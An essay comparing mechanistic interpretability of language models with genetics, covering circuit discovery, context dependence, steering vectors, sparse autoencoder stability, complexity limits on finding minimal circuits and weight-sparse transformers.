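Even Elimadi's ranking differs from an association study, which estimates a variant's average effect over people who differ in their other variants and in their circumstances. A circuit describes how one network, with fixed weights, produces its answers on inputs that a researcher chose. The nearest equivalent of a population is the set of prompts. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes its own "population-level" circuits, one for each task, from attribution graphs, which cover one prompt each.

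Most circuit studies test a model on very similar prompts, which is like studying height only among siblings who grew up in the same house. Elimadi's 1,000 test sentences all come from templates with two names, in one of two orders. More varied sentences would probably involve more features, so 343 features for 90 percent is likely a low estimate for the general ability to keep track of who gave what to whom. An attribution graph explains the model's behaviour on only a single prompt.

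The comparison with polygenic traits works best for this long tail. In GPT-2 Small, a few dozen features make strong contributions and more than a thousand make tiny ones, and each further step towards a complete account takes more work than the last. This is close to the mixture that Nanda's team described. The comparison works less well for rough explanations of narrow behaviours, where a few percent of the connections can be enough. It works least well for single answers like "Austin", where a handful of feature groups gave an explanation that passed a direct test, because geneticists have no explanation of height that compact, even for one person.

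Even if each behaviour came from a compact circuit, the whole model could still be complicated. Thousands of diseases each come from a fault in a single gene. Each has a fairly short explanation, but together the explanations fill databases, and learning one does little to explain the next. A language model could similarly need a separate short explanation for each of a million behaviours.

Researchers have also mostly counted the parts behind behaviours they expected to be easy to study. Completing a repeated phrase or recalling a capital city has one right answer, so the result is simple to measure. Geneticists also had their early successes with single-gene diseases, and anyone who judged the whole field by those would have expected too much. Refusing a dangerous request or telling the truth under pressure is less well defined and might draw on much more of the network. Venkatesh leaves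 open whether the circuits behind deception or the pursuit of goals are as concentrated as those for names and facts.

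## Whether a part keeps its role when the context changes

A short list of parts explains a behaviour only if each part keeps doing the same job in new settings. If researchers work out 1,000 features in one kind of text and have to start again for the next kind, a longer catalogue brings them little closer to understanding the model. Biologists know this problem well, because almost every cell in a body carries the same genome, yet a liver cell and a neuron use it very differently.

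### Transcription factors and enhancers

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA with an enzyme called a polymerase. *Transcription factors* are proteins that attach to DNA and recruit the polymerase. In bacteria, each factor attaches to specific sites on the DNA. Human factors are much less selective, according to Quanta Magazine, and they tend to work in pairs or groups.

The groups gather on enhancers, most of which become active only when the right combination of factors is present. Karen Adelman, who studies gene regulation at Harvard Medical School, compares this to the logical operation AND, because a gene controlled this way needs several signals at once, whereas a bacterial gene usually needs only one.

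The same factor can activate a gene in one cell type and silence it in another, depending on which other factors are present. In a simplified example, factor F attaches to the same stretch of DNA in liver and muscle cells. Liver cells also contain factor G, and F and G together attract the polymerase, so the gene becomes more active. Muscle cells contain factor H instead, and F and H together attract enzymes that pack the surrounding DNA tightly, which keeps the polymerase out and silences the gene. A biologist who had studied only liver cells would correctly call F an activator in those cells, but the label would be wrong for muscle cells. Cells can also cut and join the RNA copy of a factor's gene in different ways, sometimes producing one version of the protein that activates genes and another that suppresses them.

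Enhancers are hard to match to genes, partly because the two can be far apart. An enhancer may also influence several genes, or be one of many that a gene depends on. A protein called cohesin pulls the DNA into loops that bring distant enhancers close to a gene, where regulatory proteins cluster loosely and touch only weakly and briefly. These loops keep changing, and at any moment they differ even between two skin cells. Biologists can disable an enhancer and see which genes respond, but the result may hold only for the type of cell they tested. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, called it "embarrassing" that 25 years after the Human Genome Project nobody knows where all the enhancers are or which genes they control.

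### Why trait variants and gene-activity variants rarely match

Most variants linked to diseases and other traits lie outside the coding parts of genes, so they probably act by changing how active a gene is. To look for these changes, biologists measure the activity of each gene in tissue samples from many people and test which variants go with higher or lower activity. If a variant linked to diabetes also changed the activity of a nearby gene, that gene would be a good candidate for further study.

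The two lists overlap much less than biologists had hoped. One large analysis found a matching gene-activity variant for only 43 percent of trait variants overall, and for only 21 percent in the typical trait. Samples of whole adult tissue would miss variants that act only in certain cells or at certain stages of development, which could explain the low overlap. But when researchers measured gene activity in stem cells as they developed towards neurons, they found only about 10 percent more matches for neurological traits.

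*Systematic differences in discovery of genetic effects on gene expression* (Mostafavi, Spence and colleagues, 2023) found that studies of traits and studies of gene activity tend to detect different variants. It compared 22,119 variants linked to 44 traits with 118,996 variants linked to gene activity in 38 tissues. The table shows the share of each group that has certain properties, with the share for comparable control variants in brackets.

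| Property | Trait variants | Gene-activity variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest gene tolerates little damage | 26% (21%) | 12% (18%) |
| Nearest gene codes for a transcription factor | 15% (10%) | 7% (9%) |
| Within 10,000 letters of the start of a gene | 22% (17%) | 43% (23%) |

Their explanation starts from a simple chain. A variant changes a gene's activity by *β*, and each unit of activity changes the trait by *γ*. By the earlier formula, a variant with frequency *p* then explains

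2*p*(1 − *p*)*β*² of the variance in activity, and 2*p*(1 − *p*)*β*²*γ*² of the variance in the trait.

Suppose two variants each have a frequency of one half, and we measure everything in standard deviations. Variant X has a strong effect on an unimportant gene (*β* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.02). It explains 12.5 percent of the variance in that gene's activity but only 0.005 percent of the variance in the trait. Variant Y has a weak effect on an important gene (*β* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.2), and explains 0.5 percent of the variance in activity and 0.02 percent of the variance in the trait. A typical gene-activity study detects only variants that explain at least a few percent of the variance in activity, so it finds X and misses Y. The rule for association studies, *N* ≈ 30/*q*², gives the sample size needed for an even chance of detection, which is 150,000 people for Y and 600,000 for X. An association study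 of 300,000 people will therefore probably find Y and miss X. The two studies' lists then don't overlap, even though both variants act through gene activity in the same cells.

Natural selection makes this worse. People with a variant that strongly disrupts an important gene tend to have fewer surviving children, so such variants stay rare and are hard to detect. As a result, gene-activity studies work least well for the most important genes.

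Mostafavi and colleagues agree that cell type and timing explain part of the mismatch between the two catalogues, but such a mismatch is weaker evidence of context dependence than it seems. They doubt that larger samples alone will remove it, because the same bias appears in a gene-activity study of about 32,000 blood samples. They recommend combining several other kinds of experiment.

### Polygenic scores in other populations

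A *polygenic score* predicts a trait by adding up a person's variants, each weighted by its estimated effect. These scores are less accurate in populations other than the one that supplied the data, which is why the height variants explained much less of the variance in people of mostly African ancestry than in Europeans.

A genetic score for height could predict less well in another population even if every variant had exactly the same effect in everyone. Many variants in a score are only markers for a nearby variant that affects height. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, the marker captures 0.9², or 81 percent, of the variance the other variant contributes. In a population where the correlation is 0.4, it captures 16 percent. Frequency also matters. A variant found on 30 percent of chromosomes in one population and 2 percent in another explains less than a tenth as much of the variance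 in the second, even though each copy adds the same amount to height.

These two causes probably account for most of the loss for height, so variants that affect height seem largely to keep their roles across populations. Variants that affect traits more dependent on social conditions may not. Jencks gives the example of a society that keeps red-haired children out of school. A score for illiteracy built there would include the variants for red hair, and it would fail in any country without that rule.

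### Why the effects still add up

If genes work through combinations of factors, a variant's effect should depend on a person's other variants, and a method that allows for this should predict traits better than one that adds up each variant's separate effect. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 28 traits in data from 125,000 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry, in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*. They trained neural networks, which can represent interactions between variants, and compared them with standard linear scores. The typical network performed 93.2 percent as well as the linear score. When they also gave both methods information on people's environments, the figure was 94.9 percent.

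They also trained networks without the steps that allow interactions. The full networks did better by a median of 6.9 percent, which suggests that some interactions exist but matter little for prediction. Part of this small gain could be a false signal. If two measured variants each partly track an unmeasured third, the pair may track it better than either alone, which looks like an interaction. In simulations of a trait with purely additive effects, the full networks still did 3.7 percent better, though the researchers had a correction that removed most of this false signal.

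*Modeling gene interactions in polygenic prediction via geometric deep learning* reports a better result for a network designed around interactions between genes. The network improved on every method in the comparison, by 8.5 percent for height and 11.6 percent for body-mass index. These gains are relative, so an 8.5 percent gain would raise a score that explained 40 percent of the variance to a little over 43 percent. The simulations by Kelemen and colleagues are a reason not to credit the whole gain to interactions.

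A nearly additive result doesn't mean that the biology is additive. Suppose a gene adds 1 unit to a trait only in people who carry both variant A and variant B, and that half the population carries each. The best linear score gives each variant a weight of 0.5 and subtracts 0.25 from everyone:

| Variants carried | True value | Linear score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 |
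| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The score explains two thirds of the variance, even though the mechanism is a pure AND. If a share *p* of the population carries each variant, the score explains 2*p*/(1 + *p*) of the variance, which is 95 percent when *p* is 0.9. Kelemen and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a trait produced entirely by four-way interactions. Networks that could represent interactions did only about 10 percent better than those that couldn't.

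Most variants also change a gene's activity only slightly, and the effects of small changes to a complicated system roughly add up, just as a short enough piece of a curve is nearly straight.

The weight of 0.5 for variant A is a correct average but wrong for every individual, because A adds 1 unit in people who carry B and nothing in people who don't. Data from another million people would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise without revealing the two groups. The weight also depends on how common B is, and would be 0.9 in a population where nine in ten people carry it. Geneticists can therefore predict traits quite well with additive scores while knowing very little about what a variant does in a particular person or cell.

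### Circuits on reworded prompts

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can change the context themselves. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this with GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). That circuit is supposed to discard the name that appears twice and output the other one. The researchers added "Mary was happy" before the part of the prompt where John gives the drink. Both names then appeared twice, so the method should have failed, but the model still ranked "Mary" above "John" with about 89 percent confidence.

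The researchers then tested the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's preference for the right name divided by the full model's, so the ideal score is 1.

| Prompt | Model's preference | Circuit's preference | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

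The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain. The test neutralises everything outside the circuit, which here included the paths that would have carried the repeated "Mary" to the duplicate-detecting heads. The heads could respond only to the repeated "John", which made the task easy. When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, the circuits they found contained all the same heads and had 92 and 85 percent of connections in common with the original. The parts had mostly kept their roles, but the usual description of what they did together was incomplete.

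Circuits for other tasks are less stable. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects, using 1,000 sentences built from different templates. They found a separate circuit for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped considerably within each group but barely at all between them. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can ever find one circuit that covers the whole task. They also tried models trained to have few connections and found no strong evidence that this solved the problem.

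However, low overlap alone doesn't prove that a model uses different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated text, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but a circuit found with rare words generally worked on common ones too. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency returned different circuits. When a network has several routes to the same result, a search that removes connections one at a time can keep any of those routes.

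It is therefore better to test whether a circuit still works in the new setting. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for four tasks in three models. They wrote several versions of each task, such as active and passive sentences, found a circuit for each version and tried it on the others. Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, only one in 86, and neither in 7.

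Results varied by task. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence always transferred. In another task, the model read a list of objects in boxes and had to recall what was in one of them. A circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that object but only 0.27 on the eighth. Transfer in only one direction often isn't evidence that parts changed roles, since the circuit for a harder version of a task may contain the whole circuit for an easier one plus some extra parts.

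Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with a high score can contain two mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the boxes task, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found using an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so a researcher who didn't know about the mixture could easily have mistaken it for one mechanism. The linear score for variants A and B has the same weakness, since a good average fit conceals two groups.

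Attention heads can pass several tests of their role in a computation and still not transfer to a new prompt. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes heads that the model needed for its answer and from which researchers could read the relevant information. Restoring the heads' output after damage also repaired the answer on the same prompt. But moving that output into a different prompt did not cleanly transfer the computation.

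### Steering that works on average

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make one for agreeableness, for instance, they collect pairs of prompts, one with an agreeable answer and one without, and average the difference in activations:

*v* = average of (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

They then replace *h* with *h* + *αv* while the model runs, where *α* sets the strength.

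*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that a steering vector's effect varied widely from one input to the next. For many behaviours, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the inputs. This was partly because the model reacted differently depending on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they made the vectors. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in the two models tested, a Llama and a Qwen. The vectors also had weaker effects when researchers added new instructions to the prompt.

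A follow-up, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), used 250 examples to make each vector and 500 to test it. The researchers tried several ways of writing the prompts. With each one, the vectors moved the model in the intended direction on average, but 29 to 43 percent of individual cases moved the other way. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the vector controlled the behaviour.

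The researchers also found that vectors worked more reliably when the differences *h*₊ − *h*₋ for separate pairs pointed in similar directions. Differences that point in many directions are a warning sign, because their average may not correspond to anything the model uses, and the behaviour probably has no single direction.

### When other parts compensate

A part's apparent importance can also depend on which other parts are working. In *self-repair*, other parts compensate for a missing one, as the backup heads do in the circuit for indirect objects. Suppose a head normally adds 3 units to the model's preference for the right name, and other heads supply 2 units when it is removed. Ablating the head then lowers the preference by only 1 unit, which makes the head look a third as important as it is, and if the other heads supplied all 3 units, it would look irrelevant.

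Two parts that can replace each other both look unimportant when researchers remove them one at a time. Removing both reveals the redundancy, but there are many pairs to try. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and its 32,491 connections form about 528 million pairs. Biologists face a similar difficulty when they disable a gene and another takes over its function.

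A large effect from ablating a part shows that the model needed it on the inputs tested, but because of self-repair, a small effect may mean only that another part compensated. Self-repair particularly complicates searches for compact circuits, because a search may drop one of two interchangeable parts and report a smaller circuit than the model ordinarily uses.

### Sparse autoencoders that disagree

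The tests above check whether a fixed set of parts changes roles. With sparse autoencoders, the parts themselves can change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. The two runs differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each of the roughly 32,000 features in one autoencoder with the best available match in the other. They counted a pair as shared only if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the directions used to detect them and in the directions used to reconstruct them (identical directions score 1).

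Separate training runs shared only 42 percent of their dictionary entries. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

Many of the entries that the two runs did not share still had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

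Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each entry reappeared. About 52 percent of entries reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent in almost none. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this study used a different model, a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule. Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries mostly responded to punctuation, fragments of words and other surface details.

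The unstable entries differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activations. Similarly, a range of colours can be divided into red, yellow and blue or into orange, green and purple, and neither division is wrong. The same effect appeared in artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell at first with more training, then levelled off at about 8 percent.

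Stability across runs is also a better check than a plausible label. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, some entries' labels still scored high, but few of those entries reappeared in other runs.

### Carrying a result to another model

A new model is also a change of context, and researchers would have much more work if they had to start again with every release. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction found in one model could work in another. For 110 pairs of models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, they fitted a linear map between the two models' activations and used it to transfer, among other things, a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests.

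A map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54 percent of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. After the researchers added unlabelled prompts of the kind that models refuse, it recovered 102 percent, while control directions recovered at most 1 percent. Polygenic scores similarly do worse in populations that the original data barely covered, and adding data from those populations improves them.

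*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives less reason to expect circuits for reasoning to transfer between models. The similarity between different models' activations was 0.88 out of 1 while they processed the input, but fell to 0.27 after they settled on an answer. Findings about how models read a prompt should therefore transfer better than findings about what they do with it later. Armstrong and colleagues tested transfer directly, which is stronger evidence than a similarity score. However, they transferred single directions, and a circuit with many steps may be harder to transfer.

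### Which problems more experiments can solve

More experiments help when something researchers can observe determines a part's role, because they can then include that context in the explanation. Once biologists know that factor F activates a gene alongside G and silences it alongside H, they can predict what F will do in a new type of cell by checking which partner is present. Similarly, the circuit for objects in boxes weakened in a regular way as the object's position moved further from the one where researchers had found the circuit.

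The amount of work depends on how many contexts there are. Twenty factors that can each be present or absent allow about a million combinations, but biologists need to study only those that occur in real cells. Nobody has a similar list of contexts for prompts. As a partial solution, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by the connections that matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. This lets researchers discover contexts they hadn't thought of, but only among the examples they collected.

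More data of the same kind don't help when the part is an average over different mechanisms. Variant A's weight would still be 0.5 in a larger sample, and an unreliable steering vector would still point in the same average direction with more examples. Researchers first have to split the cases, for example by whether people carry variant B.

The choice of part is more doubtful when several sets of parts fit the evidence equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should claim about a model only what all the explanations compatible with the evidence have in common. If an intervention makes a model refuse a set of test prompts, researchers can conclude that it causes refusal on prompts like those, but not that they have found the only refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. In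 a pilot check of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

When a sparse autoencoder's entries change from one training run to the next, researchers can describe the region those entries share, but not label each entry separately. Studying one of them on more prompts would reveal more about a division of that region that the next run might not repeat. Geneticists rarely have this problem with variants, so their findings from different cells and populations can accumulate. Interpretability researchers can reduce the problem by keeping only the entries that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several runs, built a new dictionary from the most stable ones and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as a normal dictionary.

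## What full access to a network allows that biology lacks

Gerasimov and colleagues found out which dictionary entries were stable by training the same kind of autoencoder 96 times. Biologists can't repeat a person's development in this way. Potts and Ho expect interpretability to go further than biology has, mainly because researchers can experiment on networks so freely. This freedom consists of several separate abilities, some more valuable than others.

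### Five advantages and their biological limits

| With a network, researchers can | In biology |
| --- | --- |
| Record every activation for any input | Most ways of measuring a cell's RNA or proteins destroy the cell, and each captures only some molecules at one moment |
| Set any weight or activation to an exact value | Gene editing can change a chosen letter of DNA, but it misses some cells and sometimes alters other places as well |
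| Repeat a run exactly | Two cells with the same DNA in the same dish behave differently, partly by chance |
| Test millions of changes cheaply | A laboratory can disable each of 20,000 genes in a large pool of cells, but those genes form about 200 million pairs |
| Retrain the system under different rules | Biologists can rebuild the genome of a simple bacterium, but they can't rerun the evolution of a species |

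Of these advantages, exact repetition may matter most for diminishing returns. Suppose removing a part lowers a measured response by 0.1 percentage points. In a network, two runs on the same input, one with the part and one without, reveal this difference. If the same response in living cells varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, biologists would need about 20,000 samples in each group for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

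Genetic studies of height had diminishing returns largely because weaker effects take larger samples to detect. A network's response to a single input has no sampling noise, so a tiny effect is no harder to measure than a large one. The problem partly returns when researchers want to know a component's average effect over many prompts, since they have to sample the prompts.

All five abilities help researchers find out what happens when they change something. Researchers still have to decide which parts to change, which behaviour to measure and what the result means. Two systems outside AI show how hard those decisions can still be.

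### A microprocessor with no hidden parts

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. Their simulation showed the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, so they had the kind of access that interpretability researchers have. They also knew how the chip works, because people designed it and engineers can explain it in terms of registers, adders and other standard units.

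In their main experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors do elementary operations that only some of the games used, but someone who didn't know how computers work might conclude that some of them were specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

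Other methods also gave results that looked meaningful. The activity of some transistors correlated with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they had no special role in producing it. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors recovered the chip's clock and the signals for reading and writing memory, which are real parts of its design. But none of the analyses revealed the hierarchy an engineer would describe, from transistors to logic gates to adders and registers.

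The study gives strong reason not to infer a part's purpose from what fails without it, but it is weaker evidence that full access can't lead to understanding. Starting a game is a coarse behaviour involving thousands of operations. An investigator would have had a better chance of finding the adder by making the chip add pairs of small numbers and then changing several transistors at once. Interpretability researchers already choose narrow tasks and test combinations of parts, though they have no engineer's diagram of a language model to check their answers against.

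Researchers can, however, build small networks whose workings they already know. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model that computes simple logical functions in known steps to test the kind of tool behind attribution graphs. The tool could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, so its explanation matched the model's outputs but hid the steps that produced them. In the Dallas example, the equivalent error would be an arrow straight from Dallas to Austin when the model had computed Texas as an intermediate step. Such tests reveal a method's errors before anyone relies on it. Biologists can seldom run them because there are few organisms whose workings they already know.

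### A bacterium with 473 genes

Biologists have also tried to make an organism simple enough to understand. Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, started with a bacterium that had 901 genes and removed as many as they could while keeping it alive and growing at a reasonable rate. The result, JCVI-syn3.0, had 473 genes, fewer than any organism known to grow independently in nature. The team had written out every letter of its DNA and could rebuild it with any gene missing. Yet they didn't know the specific function of 149 of the genes, nearly a third. For some of these they knew the general type, such as a protein that carries something across the membrane, but not what it carried.

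Their first design, based largely on existing knowledge of molecular biology, didn't produce a living cell. One difficulty was redundancy, which GPT-2's backup heads also create. In some pairs of genes, either gene could do the same essential job, so the cell died only when both were removed.

Later work explained part of what was left. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer et al., 2019) reconstructed nearly all of the metabolism of JCVI-syn3A, a sturdier version with 493 genes. Annotations or experimental evidence supported 98 percent of the reactions in the model, but the function of 30 essential genes was still unclear. The 30 can't be compared directly with the 149, because the strain differed and the 30 don't include genes whose general type was known.

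The sturdier version also showed that even a simple trait can depend heavily on genes nobody understands. Cells of JCVI-syn3.0 grew into irregular shapes. In *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell* (2021), Pelletier and colleagues traced this to seven missing genes that were needed together for normal division. Two were well-known division genes, one coded for an enzyme that acts on an unidentified substance, and four coded for membrane proteins of unknown function. A year later, in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg and colleagues simulated much of the cell's chemistry on a computer. They did not need to know what every gene did, so here too researchers could predict more than they could explain.

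Biologists could list every gene in the minimal cell and delete any of them, but that wasn't enough to learn what the genes did. It did give them a finite list of unexplained genes to work through, which nobody yet has an equivalent of for a language model. They still had to study the cell's chemistry with slow, imperfect measurements, so the minimal cell doesn't show how much they would have learned if they could have recorded everything.

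### Finding the smallest circuit can be infeasible

Even with perfect measurements, researchers would still have to search for the circuit that explains a network's answer. In the simplest version of the problem, a circuit explains an answer if it gives the same answer with every other neuron switched off, and researchers want the smallest such circuit. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, and testing them all at a billion per second would take some 8 million years.

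*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that no method can avoid this kind of explosion on every network if P ≠ NP. That condition means roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Most computer scientists believe it is true, but nobody has proved it.

The proof turns another hard problem into a question about circuits. Imagine a list of people and of which pairs know each other, and ask whether it contains a group of *k* people who all know one another. For large groups, no one has a method that is fast on every list. Adolfi and colleagues showed how to build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each acquaintance and two more. It contains a sufficient circuit of

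*k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2

neurons exactly when the list contains such a group. For a group of 20, that is 190 + 20 + 2, or 212 neurons. Anyone with a fast way to find the smallest circuit in every network could therefore solve the acquaintance problem fast as well. The network has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow doesn't help.

No fast method can guarantee even a nearly smallest circuit, such as one within 50 neurons of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest as researchers like in percentage terms. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the results to many other questions, including which neurons to remove to change an answer. It also proves that finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still than finding one that matches it on a single input. The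 researchers think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one set of prompts often fail on others.

All these proofs assume that the researcher knows every weight and can run any experiment, so more access can't remove the difficulty they describe. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reached a similar result about understanding neural circuits in general, even without the practical obstacles to studying them, so brains and networks share this problem.

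Some useful problems remain easy for a computer, such as finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. Another is finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. Suppose a researcher lines up 1,000 neurons and removes them from one end. The answer is right with all of them present, and we can assume it is wrong with none, so at some point removing one more neuron makes it wrong. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about ten tests. The neurons left just before that point form the circuit, but hundreds of them may contribute nothing to the answer. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods, which remove one component at a time, are suited to this easier problem. This would fit the finding that repeated searches return different circuits.

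The results hold for the worst case, and language models are not trained to encode puzzles about acquaintances. Networks that learn from text may have regularities that make their circuits easier to find. Most of the proofs also require a circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly, while researchers often accept one that restores 85 or 90 percent of a preference. Computer scientists routinely solve large examples of problems that are infeasible in the worst case, such as the satisfiability problem. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit questions into that problem and use the programs that already work well on it.

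They accept that trained networks could have such helpful structure, but in 2025 they judged that the evidence was against it because existing methods gave such inconsistent results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a later study by Arora, Wu and colleagues, gives some reason for more hope. It found that a language model's computations can be described about as sparsely using the perceptrons' own neurons as using the features of a sparse autoencoder, and it used this to trace circuits directly in the neurons. A sparse description doesn't prove that a circuit is the smallest one, but it makes the search much less like the constructed puzzles.

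The proofs rule out a general method that always finds the best explanation, and they give a good reason to distrust claims that a circuit is minimal. They still leave open the possibility of finding good explanations of particular behaviours, and the option of changing the network.

### Training models to have few connections

Researchers can make a network simpler as it learns, whereas biologists could simplify their bacterium only by deleting genes it had already evolved. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron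 in such a model has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To isolate a circuit, they gave each neuron and channel a switch that, when off, froze it at its average activation over the training text. An automatic procedure adjusted the switches to keep as few parts as possible while the model still achieved a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

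For comparison, they applied the same procedure to an ordinary, *dense* model that predicted text equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given level of task performance. Removing only a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, so the model can close the quotation with the matching mark.

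The researchers used a second circuit to make a testable prediction. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. In 10 word fragments, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.15 tells them apart. In 100 fragments, two open brackets give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way. This is a better test of understanding than repeating the original task, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake that nobody had looked for.

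The researchers examined only three circuits this closely, spent about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. Even the bracket circuit's six main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

With the total number of weights held constant, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making the models wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of the same ability, both in training and in use. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this are about 16 times as fast as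 the general-purpose ones, and scattered weights can't make good use of them. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers called the inefficiency "terrible" and described having to train new models as a downside they accept to get clean circuits.

The circuits may also be less faithful than they look. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the models compute. This can happen because the extraction procedure looks for a small set of parts that can do the task while the others are frozen, and the full model might do it differently. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits didn't meet the stricter standard of *causal scrubbing*, in which researchers replace the supposedly irrelevant parts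 with values from randomly chosen other inputs. The successful prediction about long lists is good evidence for the bracket circuit, but each of the other circuits needs its own test.

### From sparse models back to ordinary ones

Companies won't replace their models with ones that cost 100 times as much to run, so Gao and colleagues proposed using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the two side by side with *bridges*, small components that convert the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention or perceptron step. The training aims to keep text predictions good when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

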